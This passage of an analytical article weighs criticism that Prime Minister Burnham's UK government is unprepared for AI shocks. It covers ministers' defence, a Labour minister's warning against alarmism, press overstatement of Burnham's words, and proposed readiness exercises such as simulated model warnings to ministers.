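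This method suits the AISI directors' uncertainty because nobody has to decide which future is most likely. But it only has an effect if ministers change policies that fail the test. Kendall had already concluded, without a formal exercise, that the world could not wait until the following November for significant progress, as Burnham conceded to the MPs that afternoon.

### The government's defence

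Ministers have a reasonable case. In his September letter to Byrne, Narayan called the safety and security of the British people the government's "overriding priority" and said that it was strengthening resilience across departments, though the letter was too short to show how. But Britain has an institute that found serious faults in leading models, and even the government's critics value it. Kendall listed it among the country's strengths, and Byrne's committee praised its work.

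Burnham had also been in office for only four months. Ministers had neglected departments' computer systems for many years, and nobody could have replaced those systems by November. He also had many other subjects to deal with. The Resolution Foundation and UK in Changing Europe's *Policy Landscape 2026* (2026), a survey of the problems facing the new government, covers AI as one of 22 subjects. Its editors wrote in September that there was a general sense he had made "a decent start", though they were judging his government as a whole.

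If the worst dangers can only be dealt with internationally, persuading other countries is a form of preparation. According to Byrne's record of the session, Burnham told the MPs that Britain had no "monopoly on the wisdom" and would use its G20 presidency to bring countries together. Kendall agreed with him about that role.

This defence works better for the capability jump than for the other three shocks, because Britain can repair the DWP's computers and plan for redundancies without China's agreement. Any excuse the government has for not having done more in four months will weaken with each month.

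### The case against alarm

The government's own AI minister, Narayan, had argued for less alarm. He complained to Politics Home about "doomerism" two months before the hearing, so he was not answering Burnham. His criticism is still the most awkward for the Prime Minister, because Narayan attends his Cabinet.

There are good reasons to worry about exaggeration. A government that wrongly predicts catastrophe may be ignored the next time it gives a warning. Frightened managers may also put off using AI where it would help, such as in hospitals. And politicians have limited attention, so focusing on recursive self-improvement leaves them less time for the harms that the Open Rights Group letter described, such as AI systems that compound discrimination.

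But the middle ground that Narayan wanted is only as good as the two positions on either side of it. If one group thinks a bridge will collapse and another thinks it is safe, an engineer does not assume that the truth lies halfway between them. Narayan seems to have understood this in practice. He gave his stark warning about cyberattacks only eleven days after the remarks on doomerism, presumably because he had looked at the evidence and found it alarming.

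Some of the apparent alarm came from reporters. *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* (Lynch and Corbett, 2026), a Press Association report, began with a tipping point at which AI "causes more harm than good". Burnham had spoken of a technology that creates significant harm, which is a weaker claim. Cars cause significant harm, and most people still think they do more good than harm. The headline's "new rules" also overstated what Burnham had offered, which was principles for a conversation. Anyone who thought the warning was overdone, or the response adequate, might change their mind after reading the transcript.

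### Agreement, disagreement and evidence

By 4 December, PoliticsHome's *Where Are The Political Dividing Lines Being Drawn On AI?* (2026) had treated AI as a party-political issue, but several of the sharpest disagreements were within Labour. Burnham, Byrne, Kendall and Narayan are all Labour MPs. Burnham, Byrne and Kendall agreed that people must stay in control, that outside experts should check the companies' claims and that Britain should lead an international effort. They differed over how much British law could add and whether the government had given AI enough attention.

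Some of their claims are easier to check than others. It is a matter of record that Britain has no frontier AI law, that Burnham abolished the science department and that the action plan was late. Kendall's statement that AI had not been a top priority is a judgement supported by some evidence. "Dangerously unprepared" is also a judgement, but it is harder to assess because neither ministers nor their critics have said what being prepared would involve.

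The government could make that judgement easier by running exercises and publishing at least some of the results. It could close a copy of the Universal Credit website without notice and time how long staff took to start accepting claims another way. AISI could send ministers an invented warning about a model on a Friday evening, and officials could record when someone with authority to act read it. The results would probably be embarrassing at first, but Parliament would learn more about readiness from them than from another strategy.
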